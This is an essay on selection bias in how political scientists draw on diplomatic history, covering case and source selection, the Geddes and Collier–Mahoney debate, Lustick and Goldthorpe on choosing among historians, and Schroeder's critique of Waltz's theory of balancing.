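# Selection Bias in Political Scientists' Use of Diplomatic History

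## How political scientists turn diplomatic history into evidence

Diplomatic history is the study of how states have dealt with one another through alliances, negotiations, crises and wars. Historians write it mostly from primary sources, which are documents and testimony from the time or from a participant, such as cabinet minutes, dispatches and diaries. Political scientists who study international relations read it to learn, for example, whether threats deter attacks or whether states band together against the strongest among them. They can't run experiments on great powers, so most of their evidence has to come from the past. Few of them can do archival work on every episode they use, so most rely on secondary sources, the later accounts that historians have written from primary ones.

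Selection bias is error that arises because the evidence someone examines differs systematically from the evidence they could have examined. A scholar introduces this bias by choosing telegrams in a way that tends to favour one conclusion, not by misreading a single telegram. Reading more telegrams chosen in the same way will not correct it.

### One episode, from the tapes to the table

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, left an unusually rich record. President Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings with his advisers. But the tapes stayed closed for years, and readers relied heavily on *Thirteen Days*, the posthumous memoir of his brother Robert. During the crisis, Robert Kennedy had promised the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would also be removed. The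 published memoir describes their removal as something the president already intended, not as part of a bargain. Theodore Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted in 1989 that the diaries it was based on were more explicit about the bargain and that he had changed the passage.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev may have sent missiles to Cuba to protect it from invasion or to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range missiles, and historians weigh the two motives differently. Their writing on the crisis, with its schools, quarrels and changes of view, is its historiography. A political scientist who uses one of these books has made a source selection, a choice of which historians or documents to rely on. Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence that fits what one already expects, makes some books more attractive than others. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, warns that scholars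 who rely on historians with the same leanings as their own may find that the data already favour their theory, a problem that Ian Lustick put at the centre of a 1996 argument.

The next step is case selection, the choice of which episodes to count as evidence. Levy's test is to ask "what is this a case of?" On the view he describes, now the usual one among specialists in case studies, parts of the missile crisis are cases of coercive diplomacy, crisis management, or how leaders' beliefs shape their decisions, but the crisis as a whole is not a case of anything. The choice of class determines which other episodes it is compared with.

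The last step is coding, which means assigning an episode to a category by a stated rule. Suppose a coder has to classify American threats as successes or failures. Kennedy warned publicly in September 1962 against offensive missiles in Cuba, and the Soviets deployed them anyway, so the crisis looks like a failure. He then imposed a naval blockade and threatened worse, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, which looks like a success. With the promise about Turkey included, the outcome looks more like a trade. A coder relying only on *Thirteen Days* could easily have missed that last reading.

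Published coding rules at least make such decisions visible. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*, set out procedures for confrontations between states from 1816 to 2014, with separate variables for the minimum and maximum number of deaths. For Cuba, a minimum is easy to defend, since a Soviet missile crew shot down an American pilot over the island. The maximum depends on whether airmen who died in crashes on related flights are counted. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, go further and explain their decisions country by country, citing the literature on each, before reducing them to a table. They define an "adversary" as a country that the potential nuclear power *perceived* as an independent, direct threat to its security, grave enough to warrant the bomb. The rule is clear enough for a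 critic to check each entry against it, but historians argue about what governments perceived, so coders still depend on them.

### What survives to be read

Some selection happens before scholars reach the records. In *Turning History into Data*, Cirone and Spirling review why records go missing, and the useful distinction is whether the reason is related to the question under study. Fire destroyed the 1890 United States census, which limits what researchers can ask but should not bias their answers if the loss was random. In 1900, by contrast, the census deliberately stopped reporting county tax collections, which scholars wanted in order to trace the decay of local government in the South after the Civil War. Sorensen's edit belongs with the second kind of gap, because the people who shaped the record cared about what readers would conclude from it.

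Cirone and Spirling also separate missing data from data that never existed. A nineteenth-century return that lists no schools for a district may mean that nobody counted them, or that the district had none because it was mountainous and nearly empty. Similarly, if a ministry's papers contain no plan for an attack, the ministry may have had no plan, or its officials may have deliberately avoided writing one down.

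Historical actors also affect which cases scholars can study, because their choices decide which events happen. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect. A government that considers an attack, judges the other side's threat credible and drops the idea may leave no crisis to study, which complicates the dispute over how often deterrent threats succeed. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, a 1990 article by Geddes on the comparative study of countries, gives an example that spans centuries. If states that failed to adopt some military innovation in the sixteenth century had lost their wars and been absorbed by their neighbours, every surviving state would have the innovation by the eighteenth century. A scholar who examined all of them, or a random sample, would find no evidence that it had ever mattered.

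### Particular explanations and general ones

Historians and political scientists use episodes like the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 differently. Elman and Elman (2008), reviewing a decade of organised exchange between the two professions in *The Role of History in International Relations*, reject the stereotypes that historians lack theory and political scientists lack history. Diplomatic historians make causal arguments, but they embed them in the narrative and do not expect the explanation of one war to hold for the next. Political scientists usually treat a war as one instance of a more general phenomenon. Their profession rewards theories that are new, simple and general, so their books tend to put the history in case-study chapters between a theoretical introduction and conclusion.

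Political science and diplomatic history overlap. Some political scientists spend years on the origins of a single war, and some historians make sweeping claims. Levy thinks the real difference is that political scientists worry more about designing studies whose results apply beyond the cases they examine. This matters when political scientists use a historian's book as data, because the historian wrote it to answer her own question about one episode and had no duty to record, in terms comparable with other cases, the information a later coder would need.

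Neorealism, which Kenneth Waltz set out in 1979, is the general theory that comes up most often in these disputes. Waltz argued that because no world government exists to protect states, they come under pressure to balance against concentrated power. Balancing means opposing the strongest or most threatening state, whether by arming or by finding allies, while bandwagoning means joining that state. Very little in the theory refers to any particular country or century, so it has an enormous universe of cases, meaning all the episodes to which it is meant to apply, including those in which nothing happened. Scholars therefore have a great deal of room to choose examples.

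### Selecting on the outcome

The best-known warning about choosing examples is against selecting on the outcome, which means picking cases because the result of interest occurred. This leaves nothing to compare them with. Someone who wants to know what causes wars, for example, naturally reads about wars. Geddes points out that claiming a factor explains why countries A and B grew rich implies that countries C to G, which did not, had less of it. A study of A and B alone collects half the information needed to support that claim.

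A hypothetical example shows how large the selection bias can be. Great powers have eighty serious crises, twenty of which end in war. A scholar who suspects that arms races cause wars studies the six most famous wars.

| Invented crises | Arms race beforehand | No arms race | Share with an arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six famous wars | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| All wars, including those six | 15 | 5 | 75% |
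| Crises that ended without war | 45 | 15 | 75% |

The fact that all six wars followed arms races does not show that arms races make war more likely, because they were just as common before crises that ended peacefully as before wars in general. War followed 15 of the 60 crises preceded by an arms race and 5 of the 20 that were not, a rate of one in four for both groups. The scholar's focus on famous wars may not explain the six-out-of-six result, since six wars drawn at random from the twenty would all have had arms races about 13% of the time.

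Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba turned the warning into a rule in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994). Munck (1998), in *Canons of Research Design in Qualitative Analysis*, considered it the most widely read book on method in the field. King and his coauthors wrote that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of an outcome from cases that all share it, unless the researcher also takes other outcomes into account. They advised choosing cases by the suspected cause instead. In the invented world, that would mean choosing some crises with arms races and some without, and only then looking up how each one ended. They did not recommend random sampling for small studies. If one crisis ended in war, one in a skirmish and one in peace, a random choice of two would leave out either the war or the peace two times out of three.

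Geddes applied the warning to real arguments. Several scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all of them tightly controlled their labour movements, and concluded that this control helped growth. Geddes used State Department human rights reports to score developing countries from one to four on the repression of labour, and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, the two rose together. In the wider sample, which included slow growers, the relationship disappeared. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. She cautioned that a test with only two variables could not refute the hypothesis, but it did show that the pattern that had persuaded people came from their choice of cases.

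### The reply from case-study researchers

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accept that selection bias is common and serious, but they think its critics have confused two problems. In the strict statistical sense, keeping only cases with high outcomes usually makes a real cause look weaker. A case with little of the cause is kept only if something else raised its outcome, so other influences are widespread among the remaining cases. In their illustration, dropping every case below a cut-off reduces the slope between cause and outcome from 0.77 to 0.18. Geddes found the reverse, a relationship that was strong in the selected group and absent outside it. Collier and Mahoney therefore doubt that selection bias in this strict sense explains her result.

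Collier and Mahoney suspect that the choice of countries and the coding affected Geddes's result. She had repeated her test on 21 of the more industrialised developing countries and again found no linear relationship. They would add three East Asian exporters that seem to have dropped out of that comparison. They would also reinterpret Chile, Argentina and Uruguay as countries where powerful labour movements had helped cause the crises that then held back growth. They believe these six changes would make the correlation substantially positive, but they present this reading as tentative and call the overall result ambiguous, which seems right. It is still worrying that six debatable entries might reverse a finding drawn from about two dozen countries, because most collections of great-power crises are no larger.

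They also object to the claim that cases without variation teach nothing. If the scholar had claimed that arms races are *necessary* for war, the five wars without one, in the middle row of the invented table, would refute the claim without any evidence from peaceful crises. Levy writes that only cases in which the outcome occurred can refute a claim of necessity, and that one may be enough if the measurement is good. The 45 crises that had an arms race and stayed peaceful would refute a claim that arms races are *sufficient* for war. Claims of necessity are common in writing about single wars, where scholars often say that war would not have come without some alliance or mobilisation plan.

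Studies of one outcome can also show how a cause works. Munck, borrowing from the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, argues that one needs to know why a thing exists before asking why there is more of it in one place than in another. Levy notes that many hypotheses about how rival government departments shape foreign policy came from Graham Allison's 1971 study of the missile crisis alone. Process tracing, which means following the steps of a decision inside a single case, can establish that a mechanism operated there. It cannot show how often the mechanism operates elsewhere, and Collier and Mahoney concede that no amount of detail within a case will overcome selection bias. They also warn that people who study only extreme events are good at finding the unusual combination of circumstances behind each one, and may then mistake that combination for a general rule.

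The hardest disagreement is over which cases a theory covers. Theda Skocpol argued, from France, Russia and China, that military pressure from abroad helps to set off social revolutions. Geddes tested this on nine Latin American countries with the same class and village structures. She counted seven crushing military defeats with no revolution in the next twenty years, two revolutions with no such defeat before them, and one case, Bolivia, that fitted the theory. Collier and Mahoney reply that Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had excluded Mexico, Bolivia and Cuba by name. Since Geddes did not challenge those limits, her counterexamples fall outside the theory.

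Munck treats setting such limits on where a theory applies as real theoretical work, because the same cause may act differently in a different setting. It is also an obvious way to protect a theory from contrary evidence. Munck lists King, Keohane and Verba's rule that, after seeing the data, a theorist may widen a theory but should not narrow it without collecting new data for the narrower version. Skocpol stated her limits in the original book, so she cannot fairly be accused of adding them later to save her theory. But they leave very few countries that could prove it wrong.

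## Ian Lustick's argument about choosing among historians

Theda Skocpol based her theory of revolutions on France, Russia and China, but she relied mostly on other people's books for the history. She wrote in 1979 that a comparativist has "neither the time nor (all of) the appropriate skills to do" primary research. Geddes had questioned how far the theory applied beyond those countries. The political scientist Ian Lustick, in *History, Historiography, and Political Science* (1996), was more worried about the choice of books. He argued that researchers who choose among historians without thinking about it can easily bias the test of a theory before they code any cases. Sociologists had already been arguing about this for several years.

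### The quarrel over secondary sources

Skocpol defended the practice in 1984. She wrote that redoing the primary research for every study would be "disastrous" because it would rule out most comparative work on history. She argued that if a topic is too big for one person's archival research and specialists have already written excellent studies of its parts, those studies can serve as the basic evidence. She compared this with survey research, where analysts often reanalyze an earlier survey instead of questioning people again.

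John Goldthorpe, in *The uses of history in sociology* (1991), rejected the comparison between citing historians and reanalysing a survey. He was a sociologist who had trained as a historian, and his teachers had taught him that a historical fact is an inference from relics, meaning whatever has physically survived from the past. The relics are finite and incomplete, and nobody can know how far they resemble what was lost. Someone who reanalyses a survey goes back to its relics, the original answers, whereas someone who cites a historian relies on that historian's inferences, and another historian may reasonably have drawn different ones from the same documents.

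Goldthorpe's main example was Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), which traced three routes by which countries modernized. Moore thought that commercially minded landowners were among the king's main opponents before the English Civil War of the 1640s, and he saw "little reason to question" this. Goldthorpe traced the claim to Moore's main sources, two works by the economic historian R. H. Tawney and one by Mildred Campbell on the English yeomen. None of them is directly about the Civil War, and they contain very little evidence that a man's economic position determined which side he took.

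Many English historians were also abandoning the Tawney view by the time Moore wrote. In 1954 Douglas Brunton and Donald Pennington published a study of the members of the Long Parliament, the parliament that fought the king. It led Tawney himself to accept that the split between Royalist and Parliamentarian members had little to do with economic interest or class. Moore reworked the study's figures in an appendix to try to save the thesis Tawney had given up. In Goldthorpe's view, he only committed the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from figures about groups. Moore also called the historians he agreed with "excellent" and dismissed those less helpful to his argument as "conservative historiography".

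Goldthorpe concluded that Moore chose Tawney's account because it let him count England as a successful bourgeois revolution. That is a guess about Moore's motive, and Goldthorpe himself thought Tawney's critics had won the argument. But his complaint holds even if Tawney was right, because Moore gave no serious reason for preferring Tawney's account.

Reading more historians does not necessarily prevent selection bias. Immanuel Wallerstein, who wrote a multi-volume history of the capitalist world economy, covered more of the literature on the English Civil War than Moore and considered its controversies an advantage. He still concluded that there was a capitalist landowning class, as his theory required. Goldthorpe judged that at least as many of the authorities Wallerstein cited would have rejected this conclusion as accepted it.

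Skocpol admitted in 1984 that her field had no clear, agreed rules for using secondary sources, and that disagreement among historians was one obvious difficulty. Goldthorpe replied that without such rules, writers in the field were free to play "pick-and-mix" in history's sweetshop. They could treat historians' findings as settled facts to build on, though few historians believe that facts are like that, or they could accept that the findings were interpretations, in which case they had to explain how they chose among them without knowing the primary sources.

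He advised sociologists to test a theory in the present whenever they can, because they can then generate evidence to suit the question. This is little help to someone who studies wars between great powers. He also did not think that archives would always provide an answer. He admired Gordon Marshall's research on whether Calvinism had changed how Scots worked and handled money between about 1560 and 1707. Marshall searched hard for sources, but records of ordinary people's attitudes to work and money are very scarce, and Marshall acknowledged that the evidence he needed might not exist.

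The *British Journal of Sociology*, which had published Goldthorpe's attack, carried several replies in 1994. Michael Mann, one of his targets, wrote "in praise of macro-sociology", Nicos Mouzelis defended "grand" historical sociology, and Nicky Hart used the word "relics" against sociology itself. The distinction between relics and generated evidence can be challenged. A survey becomes a relic once it is finished, and Goldthorpe himself quoted a historian who imagined successors complaining that twentieth-century researchers had collected the wrong data. Skocpol's practical point is also stronger than Goldthorpe allowed, since hardly anyone could do archival work on revolutions in France, Russia and China. But even if all evidence consists of relics and nobody has time to visit three countries' archives, a writer who relies on Tawney, as Moore did, still has to explain why.

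### How the choice of historians tilts the test

Lustick turned this complaint into an argument about selection bias. Social scientists who use history to develop theories construct a background narrative from historians' books, then code it into the categories that matter to the theory. The coding may follow careful rules, but Lustick wrote that almost nobody had paid attention to how researchers should choose the books.

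The choice matters because historians disagree about most periods and themes of interest. Lustick stressed that they disagree about more than what happened. Historians also work with implicit theories, which guide them in deciding which events are important enough to include and which explanations are too obvious to need defending. For example, a historian who assumes that states grew by preparing for war will write a history of Prussia that focuses on regiments and taxes, while one who thinks religion and law mattered more will focus on churches and courts.

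A political scientist then wants to test the theory that war makes states. She finds the first book clearer and better informed because it answers her questions in terms close to her own. Lustick thought this attraction was inevitable, since a researcher's concepts already contain expectations about events. She codes Prussia from that book, and the result supports her theory. She has misquoted no one and followed her coding rules, but to some extent she has tested whether a historian who shared her assumptions wrote a book consistent with them.

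Researchers therefore need to address source selection separately from case selection. The advice to choose cases by the suspected cause, or even at random, does not address bias in the choice of historians. A researcher could study every European state since 1500 and still rely in each case on the historian whose views were closest to her own.

Lustick's argument has a gap, because a book that agrees with a theorist's views may also be the best one. Historians who assume that war builds states may do so because of what they found in the archives, and a true theory ought to agree with good history more often than with bad. So a match between a theorist's views and her sources does not prove bias. The evidence of bias would be stronger if she could give no reason for her choice that someone who rejected the theory would accept, and Moore's adjectives do not provide such a reason.

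### What Lustick took from White and Mink

Lustick concluded that researchers must study patterns within historiography directly, rather than what he called "History". He drew on recent theories of historical writing and cited Hayden White and Louis Mink, who had asked how historians turn records into stories.

White's *Metahistory* (1973) found that the great historians of the nineteenth century each gave the past a recognisable kind of plot. Michelet wrote romance, Ranke comedy, Tocqueville tragedy and Burckhardt satire. White argued that documents do not dictate the plot. One historian can present a revolution as a tragedy and another can present it as a liberation without either making a factual error.

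Mink's point is more awkward for anyone who codes historical accounts. Two narratives with different beginnings, endings and central subjects don't combine into a bigger narrative the way two lists of dated events combine into a longer list. He also argued that a historian's conclusions are hard to detach from the story that supports them, yet coding consists of detaching them and putting them in a table. "Gladstone acted from conviction" may be the last line of a four-hundred-page book, but it gets its meaning from the whole book.

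If White and Mink are even partly right, a researcher cannot bypass historians and use a neutral record of what happened as data. But she can find out what kinds of account exist, which assumptions separate them and where her own sources fit among them. Lustick thought responsible techniques for this were available and set out four strategies. *The Ulysses Principle* (Møller and Skaaning 2021) later proposed criteria for sifting historians' work with less bias. Scholars still cite Lustick's article often, but according to Jørgen Møller's *The Problem of History Revisited*, most seem to do so to acknowledge the problem and then carry on as before.

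### Gladstone and Irish Home Rule

One case Lustick had in mind was Moore's treatment of England, since Lustick's references include the same works by Tawney and Campbell that Goldthorpe had checked. They also include books on British politics and Ireland in the 1880s. Lustick had used this literature and faced the choice among historians himself when he wrote *Unsettled States, Disputed Lands* (1993), which compared Britain's rule in Ireland with France's in Algeria and Israel's in the West Bank and Gaza.

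In late 1885 William Gladstone, the leader of the Liberal Party, came out in favour of Home Rule, which meant giving Ireland its own parliament within the United Kingdom, without first securing his party's support. The party split, and in June 1886 the House of Commons rejected his bill by thirty votes. Historians agree on these events, but they have argued for generations about why Gladstone backed Home Rule. The *Introduction* (2008) to a volume that reopens the question quotes a remark that historians have been "chained to the task" of explaining his decision.

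J. L. Hammond's *Gladstone and the Irish Nation* (1938) presented Gladstone as morally committed to justice for Ireland. A. B. Cooke and John Vincent's *The Governing Passion* (1974), which is on Lustick's list, examined the Home Rule crisis in great detail and reached nearly the opposite view. Cooke and Vincent thought that almost none of the politicians cared about Home Rule as a policy, and that Gladstone had taken it up for tactical reasons while the others exploited the opportunity he had created. A tactical motive is easy to imagine, because the 1885 election had left 86 Irish nationalists holding the balance between the two main parties. Critics of Cooke and Vincent's approach object that it excludes ideology from the start.

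Suppose a political scientist believes leaders give up control of territory when doing so helps them at home. Gladstone confirms her theory if she relies on Cooke and Vincent, but is a counterexample if she relies on Hammond. The bill, the vote and the election results are the same in both books, and a reader of her table of cases would see only a "yes" or a "no" in the row for 1886.

Historians have the most room to disagree about motive. The choice of historian matters much less for a question such as whether Gladstone knew he would need Irish votes. But theories of deterrence, alliance and war make many claims about what leaders wanted or feared. A coder who must choose between conviction and tactics as Gladstone's motive may also be imposing a choice that Gladstone never made, because a politician can believe in a policy and still pick the most useful moment to announce it.

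### How much difference the choice can make

A hypothetical example shows how large the bias could be. A theorist has ten cases, and four historians have written independently about each one. Each account has an even chance of supporting the theory, so together the accounts give no reason to believe it. If she picks one account per case at random, she will find five confirmations on average.

If she accepts any supportive account, she fails only when all four historians disagree with her. The chance of that is one in sixteen, so on average she finds 10 × (1 − 1/16), or about 9.4, confirmations. The next table shows the results if she reads fewer accounts but still accepts any supportive one.

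| Accounts read for each case | Average confirmations out of ten | Chance of a perfect ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6% |
| 3 | 8.8 | 26% |
| 4 | 9.4 | 52% |

For a theorist who chooses in this way, reading more makes the result worse, because each additional account gives her another chance to find one that supports her theory. Her long bibliography would still look like a sign of care, as long bibliographies usually do. Wallerstein's treatment of the Civil War looks uncomfortably like this. Few real researchers would be so consistent, but one who picked the supportive account in half of her cases and chose at random in the others would still average about 7.2 confirmations, enough to make a worthless theory look respectable.

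The numbers depend on the accounts being independent, but historians build on one another. They read the same documents, train each other's students and repeat each other's mistakes. For years, many books on the Cuban missile crisis could have taken the same misleading version of the promise about Turkey from *Thirteen Days*. If all four accounts of every case copied a single original, the theorist would have no real choice among them and would again find five confirmations on average.

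Copying makes picking and mixing harder, but it also weakens one of the benefits Lustick hoped for. Studies of a few great events usually have more possible causes than cases, and then no analysis can separate the causes. Lustick thought attention to historiography would help produce studies in which "observations or cases outnumber variables". But if accounts copy one another, ten cases with four accounts each provide fewer than forty independent observations.

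The number of independent accounts the forty books provide depends on how strongly the accounts of the same case resemble one another. If each case has *n* accounts and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, a standard statistical formula treats them as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent accounts. With four accounts per case and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.6 per case, or sixteen across the ten cases. If the correlation is 1, the forty books are equivalent to ten independent accounts.

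Forty books about ten events still cover only ten cases, even if the books are fully independent. Reading four good historians of the Home Rule crisis can give a theorist a more reliable idea of why Gladstone acted, which is valuable because much of the trouble comes from misreading individual cases. Rival accounts therefore help measure uncertainty about each case, but they do much less to solve the shortage of cases.

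Dependence can also make cherry-picking easier. Schools of historians often cover many countries and periods, and their members apply the same assumptions to all of them. Suppose four schools have each written about all ten cases, and each school supports the theory either in every case or in none, again with even odds. A theorist who looks for a sympathetic school now has a 94% chance of getting ten confirmations out of ten, compared with 52% before. She could also truthfully say that she had applied one consistent approach throughout.

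Professional rivalry also adds to the range of historical accounts. Møller points out that new historical research often gets published because it overturns or questions the received view. If every established interpretation is eventually challenged, political scientists will be able to find a supportive account for almost any theory, whatever actually happened.

### Whether the argument leads to relativism

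Relativism here means the view that no account of the past is better than another. Critics have often accused White of it, and Lustick's advice to study historiography instead of "History" seems open to the same charge. If there is no true record to compare the books with, it is hard to see how a selection of them could be biased.

One way to identify selection bias is to compare a theorist's sources with the historiography she could have used. Her sources are biased if they differ systematically from it, and anyone can check this without knowing why Gladstone really took up Home Rule. Moore's reliance on Tawney fails this test because he built his account on a view that many specialists were abandoning, even though he acknowledged the work that had changed Tawney's mind.

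Choosing a representative sample of histories does not fully solve the problem. In 1975, a representative sample of books on the missile crisis would have included the error about Turkey, and balancing those books against each other would not have corrected it. The correction came when Sorensen admitted what he had done to the diaries. Isacoff (2005), in *Writing the Arab-Israeli Conflict*, also observes that schools which contradict each other cannot all be given equal weight, so balance does not mean giving each side the same space. Someone has to judge which school is better supported, and as Goldthorpe said, any rational judgement of a secondary source must in the end consider how it uses primary sources.

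Historians sometimes lose arguments on the evidence. Tawney gave ground after Brunton and Pennington examined the members of the Long Parliament one by one, though he had good reason not to. This would be hard to explain if only the plots of historical narratives mattered. White's strongest examples concern the meaning of long and complicated events, and they give much less support to doubts about whether a government sent a particular telegram.

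Møller suggests a more modest standard than truth, which is whether people who know the relevant historical literature would accept a claim. A claim they accept can later turn out to be wrong, but many claims in political science would fail even this standard. Even experts cannot settle some questions, because the necessary documents no longer exist. A theorist who needs an answer to one of those questions should report the case as uncertain, and her total may then have to be a range, such as "between four and eight out of ten".

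### Whether historians have the same problem

Historians can hardly be exempt, since White and Mink were writing about them. They too come to the archive with expectations, keep a small part of what they read and take their background from other people's books. Tawney had his own thesis about the rise of the gentry, which Moore later borrowed, and Cooke and Vincent had firm views about what politicians are like.

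Goldthorpe thought the two professions handled disagreement differently. Historians who use secondary works as background for their own research usually discuss how good those works are, and textbook writers can describe several positions without choosing one. Moore and Wallerstein needed a single answer because their larger theories depended on it. Historians can also go back to the documents when someone challenges their reading, which Moore could not do for all of his countries.

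Ten historians writing about ten crises may each have a different bias, so some of their errors could cancel out when their work is combined. The errors are more likely to be in the same direction when one theorist chooses all ten books with the same theory in mind.

Møller believes that social scientists face a much higher risk of confirmation bias than historians, because they usually read to test one argument and tend to interpret the past in light of what came later. This is plausible, though he bases it on his knowledge of the two professions and has not measured the difference. He partly blames incentives, since editors, reviewers and the researchers themselves prefer a clear finding to a tentative one. He includes his own historical work in the criticism and says he still finds it difficult to follow his own advice.

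## Paul Schroeder, Kenneth Waltz and the record of balancing

In 1994, two years before Lustick's article on how political scientists choose among historians, Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, published "Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory", in which he examined the basis for political scientists' own claims about the past. His main target was Waltz's claim, stated with very few limits, that states balance against concentrated power. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, quote Waltz's remark that hegemony, meaning the dominance of one state over the others, has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

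Schroeder charged that neorealists had asserted this pattern of balancing for the years from 1648 to 1945 without surveying what states did. They could cite the great coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, but these are well known because they led to famous wars, peace treaties and a large literature. Historians have much less to study when a small state keeps quiet until the danger passes. Someone who knows European history mainly through its great wars will probably overestimate how often states balance.

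Schroeder examined the same three centuries and concluded that balancing was fairly rare. Most threatened states tried something else if they could, and often balanced only after that failed.

### What threatened states did instead

Schroeder described several alternatives to balancing. *Hiding* means avoiding a threat, for example by declaring neutrality, taking a purely defensive position or asking another state for protection. *Transcending* means trying to end the threat for everyone through agreed rules or institutions, so that the same danger does not return. *Bandwagoning* means joining the stronger side for protection or a share of the gains, even if that means giving up some independence.

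A crisis in the Holy Roman Empire in 1785 shows how several responses could occur at once. The emperor, Joseph II of Austria, tried to acquire Bavaria by offering its ruler the Austrian Netherlands, roughly today's Belgium, in exchange. The swap would have made Austria much stronger in Germany. Frederick II of Prussia organised a League of Princes to stop it, which looks like ordinary balancing. But many of the empire's small states feared Prussia too. *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995) discusses Schroeder's account, in which some of the smallest states appealed to law and tried to form their own union because they could not stop either power by force, a response Schroeder called transcending. Frederick took over the idea of a union for his own league, so a scholar who reads only about the finished league will see balancing and miss that some of the union's first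 supporters wanted something else.

Schroeder also disputed cases that look like textbook balancing. William III, who led both England and the Dutch Republic, organised coalitions against Louis XIV of France, and historians often present him as the model balancer. In 1698 and 1700, however, he signed treaties with Louis to divide the childless Spanish king's possessions, which would have enlarged France. The arrangement collapsed when the Spanish king left everything to Louis's grandson and Louis accepted. William built the Grand Alliance only after this, in 1701, and it fought the War of the Spanish Succession. Even here, Schroeder thought England joined for imperial, colonial and commercial gains rather than to balance France.

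The dates of these treaties are undisputed, but England's motive for going to war is as debatable as Gladstone's for taking up Home Rule. A coder who requires only an alliance against the strongest state will record England as balancing in 1701, while one who also requires a balancing motive may not.

### Whose definition decides the count

Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman, then doctoral candidates at Columbia University, published a reply in 1995. They accepted that Schroeder's cases, taken together, showed states rarely balancing, and that this was a problem for Waltz. They also thought his test fairer than most because he had used a wide range of cases instead of relying on a single event. But they objected to how he interpreted the cases.

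According to the Elmans, Waltz never expected every state to balance every time. When there are several great powers, each has a reason to leave the burden of balancing to the others, so the slow and patchy opposition to Germany before both world wars is roughly what Waltz should expect. They argued that hiding and bandwagoning are also ways for a state to look after itself, and that neorealists in general assume only that states look after themselves. They added that some neorealists, such as Robert Gilpin, expect long periods of hegemony and would not find Schroeder's history surprising.

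They also suggested broadening "threat" in Waltz's theory to include threats from inside a country. A ruler who joined a stronger foreign power to survive a rebellion at home would then count as balancing against the rebels. This may be a sensible description of some rulers, but it would also turn some of Schroeder's counterexamples into confirmations without any new evidence.

Schroeder had only a few pages to answer. He wrote that the Elmans had claimed every tenable position for neorealism and left nothing that could count against it, and he compared the result to "the night in which all cows are black". He then declared victory and said he would not discuss the theory again, at least in that journal.

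He overstated this a little. The Elmans had said that evidence that states generally chose policies worse for their security than the alternatives would count against neorealism as a whole, and they had conceded that one finding counted against Waltz in particular. But the complaint about the wider school has lasted. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, points out that if both balancing and prolonged hegemony confirm some version of realism, realism cannot be disconfirmed.

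Fiammenghi also identifies an ambiguity that affects any attempt to count cases of balancing. Suppose state B is growing stronger, state A opposes it, and states C, D and E do nothing. Many scholars would say that balancing did not occur, because most of the states failed to balance. Others would say that it did if A's efforts restored a rough equality with B. The first group treats balancing as something states do, and the second treats it as a result. Waltz defended both views in his 1979 book without saying which he meant. Schroeder's examples mostly concern behaviour, so they are much stronger evidence against Waltz's theory if balancing is something states do.

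The apparent frequency of balancing also depends on which states are counted. Waltz wrote mainly about great powers, whereas Schroeder was interested in states of all sizes. In 1805 Britain, Russia and Austria fought Napoleon while Prussia stayed neutral, so three of the four other great powers balanced against France. Sweden and Naples also joined the coalition, but Spain, Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden sided with France. Including these six lowers the share that balanced to five out of ten. Adding the many small German states that tried to stay out of the war would lower it further.

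The choice of period also affects how a state is coded. Between the beginning of 1793 and the end of 1813, Prussia fought France, made peace and stayed neutral for a decade, accepted Hanover from Napoleon, fought him and lost, sent troops to help him invade Russia, and finally joined the coalition that beat him. A coder who looks at the final coalition will record Prussia as a balancer, although it was at war with France for only about four of those twenty-one years.

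### Whether Schroeder sampled any better

Schroeder made claims about frequency, such as that balancing was rare, but much like the people he criticised, he supported them by giving examples. He did not list every state that had faced a serious threat between 1648 and 1945, state a rule for choosing among them, or publish a table showing how he had classified each one. He gave no counts that another historian could check by repeating his survey.

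Schroeder's survey was still better than Waltz's in one respect, because it covered each of the main periods, including the uneventful ones, and so gave him less opportunity to skip cases that didn't fit his argument. He also had less to prove. His many counterexamples were enough to refute the claim that states *always* balance, though refuting the claim that states *tend* to balance requires a count of successes and failures. Waltz's supporters hadn't produced that count either, and Schroeder mainly set out to show that they had asserted a tendency without one.

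Relying on Schroeder also raises a problem of source selection. His book *The Transformation of European Politics 1763–1848*, published in the same year as his article, has a strong interpretation of its own. A political scientist who treats his account of the period as simply "the historical record" is doing what Lustick warned against, even if the account is unfavourable to the theory. Schroeder reported that several historians had contacted him about the article and none had criticised his history, though he thought criticism quite possible. This is weak support for his account, since historians who disagreed may not have bothered to write.

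### Coding five centuries of European coalitions

Better evidence would require fixing the set of cases before counting. Jack Levy and William Thompson attempted this for Europe in *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000* (2002), where they complained that scholars had rarely if ever tested the balancing proposition systematically. Their period runs from the French invasion of Italy, a common starting point for histories of the modern great powers, to the end of the twentieth century.

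They limited the test to great powers, identified the strongest on land, mainly by army size, and asked whether others formed a coalition against it. This design includes periods when no coalition formed against the leading power, which a writer who starts from famous coalitions would miss. It also makes motives less important, because an alliance against the leader counts whether its members wanted security or colonies.

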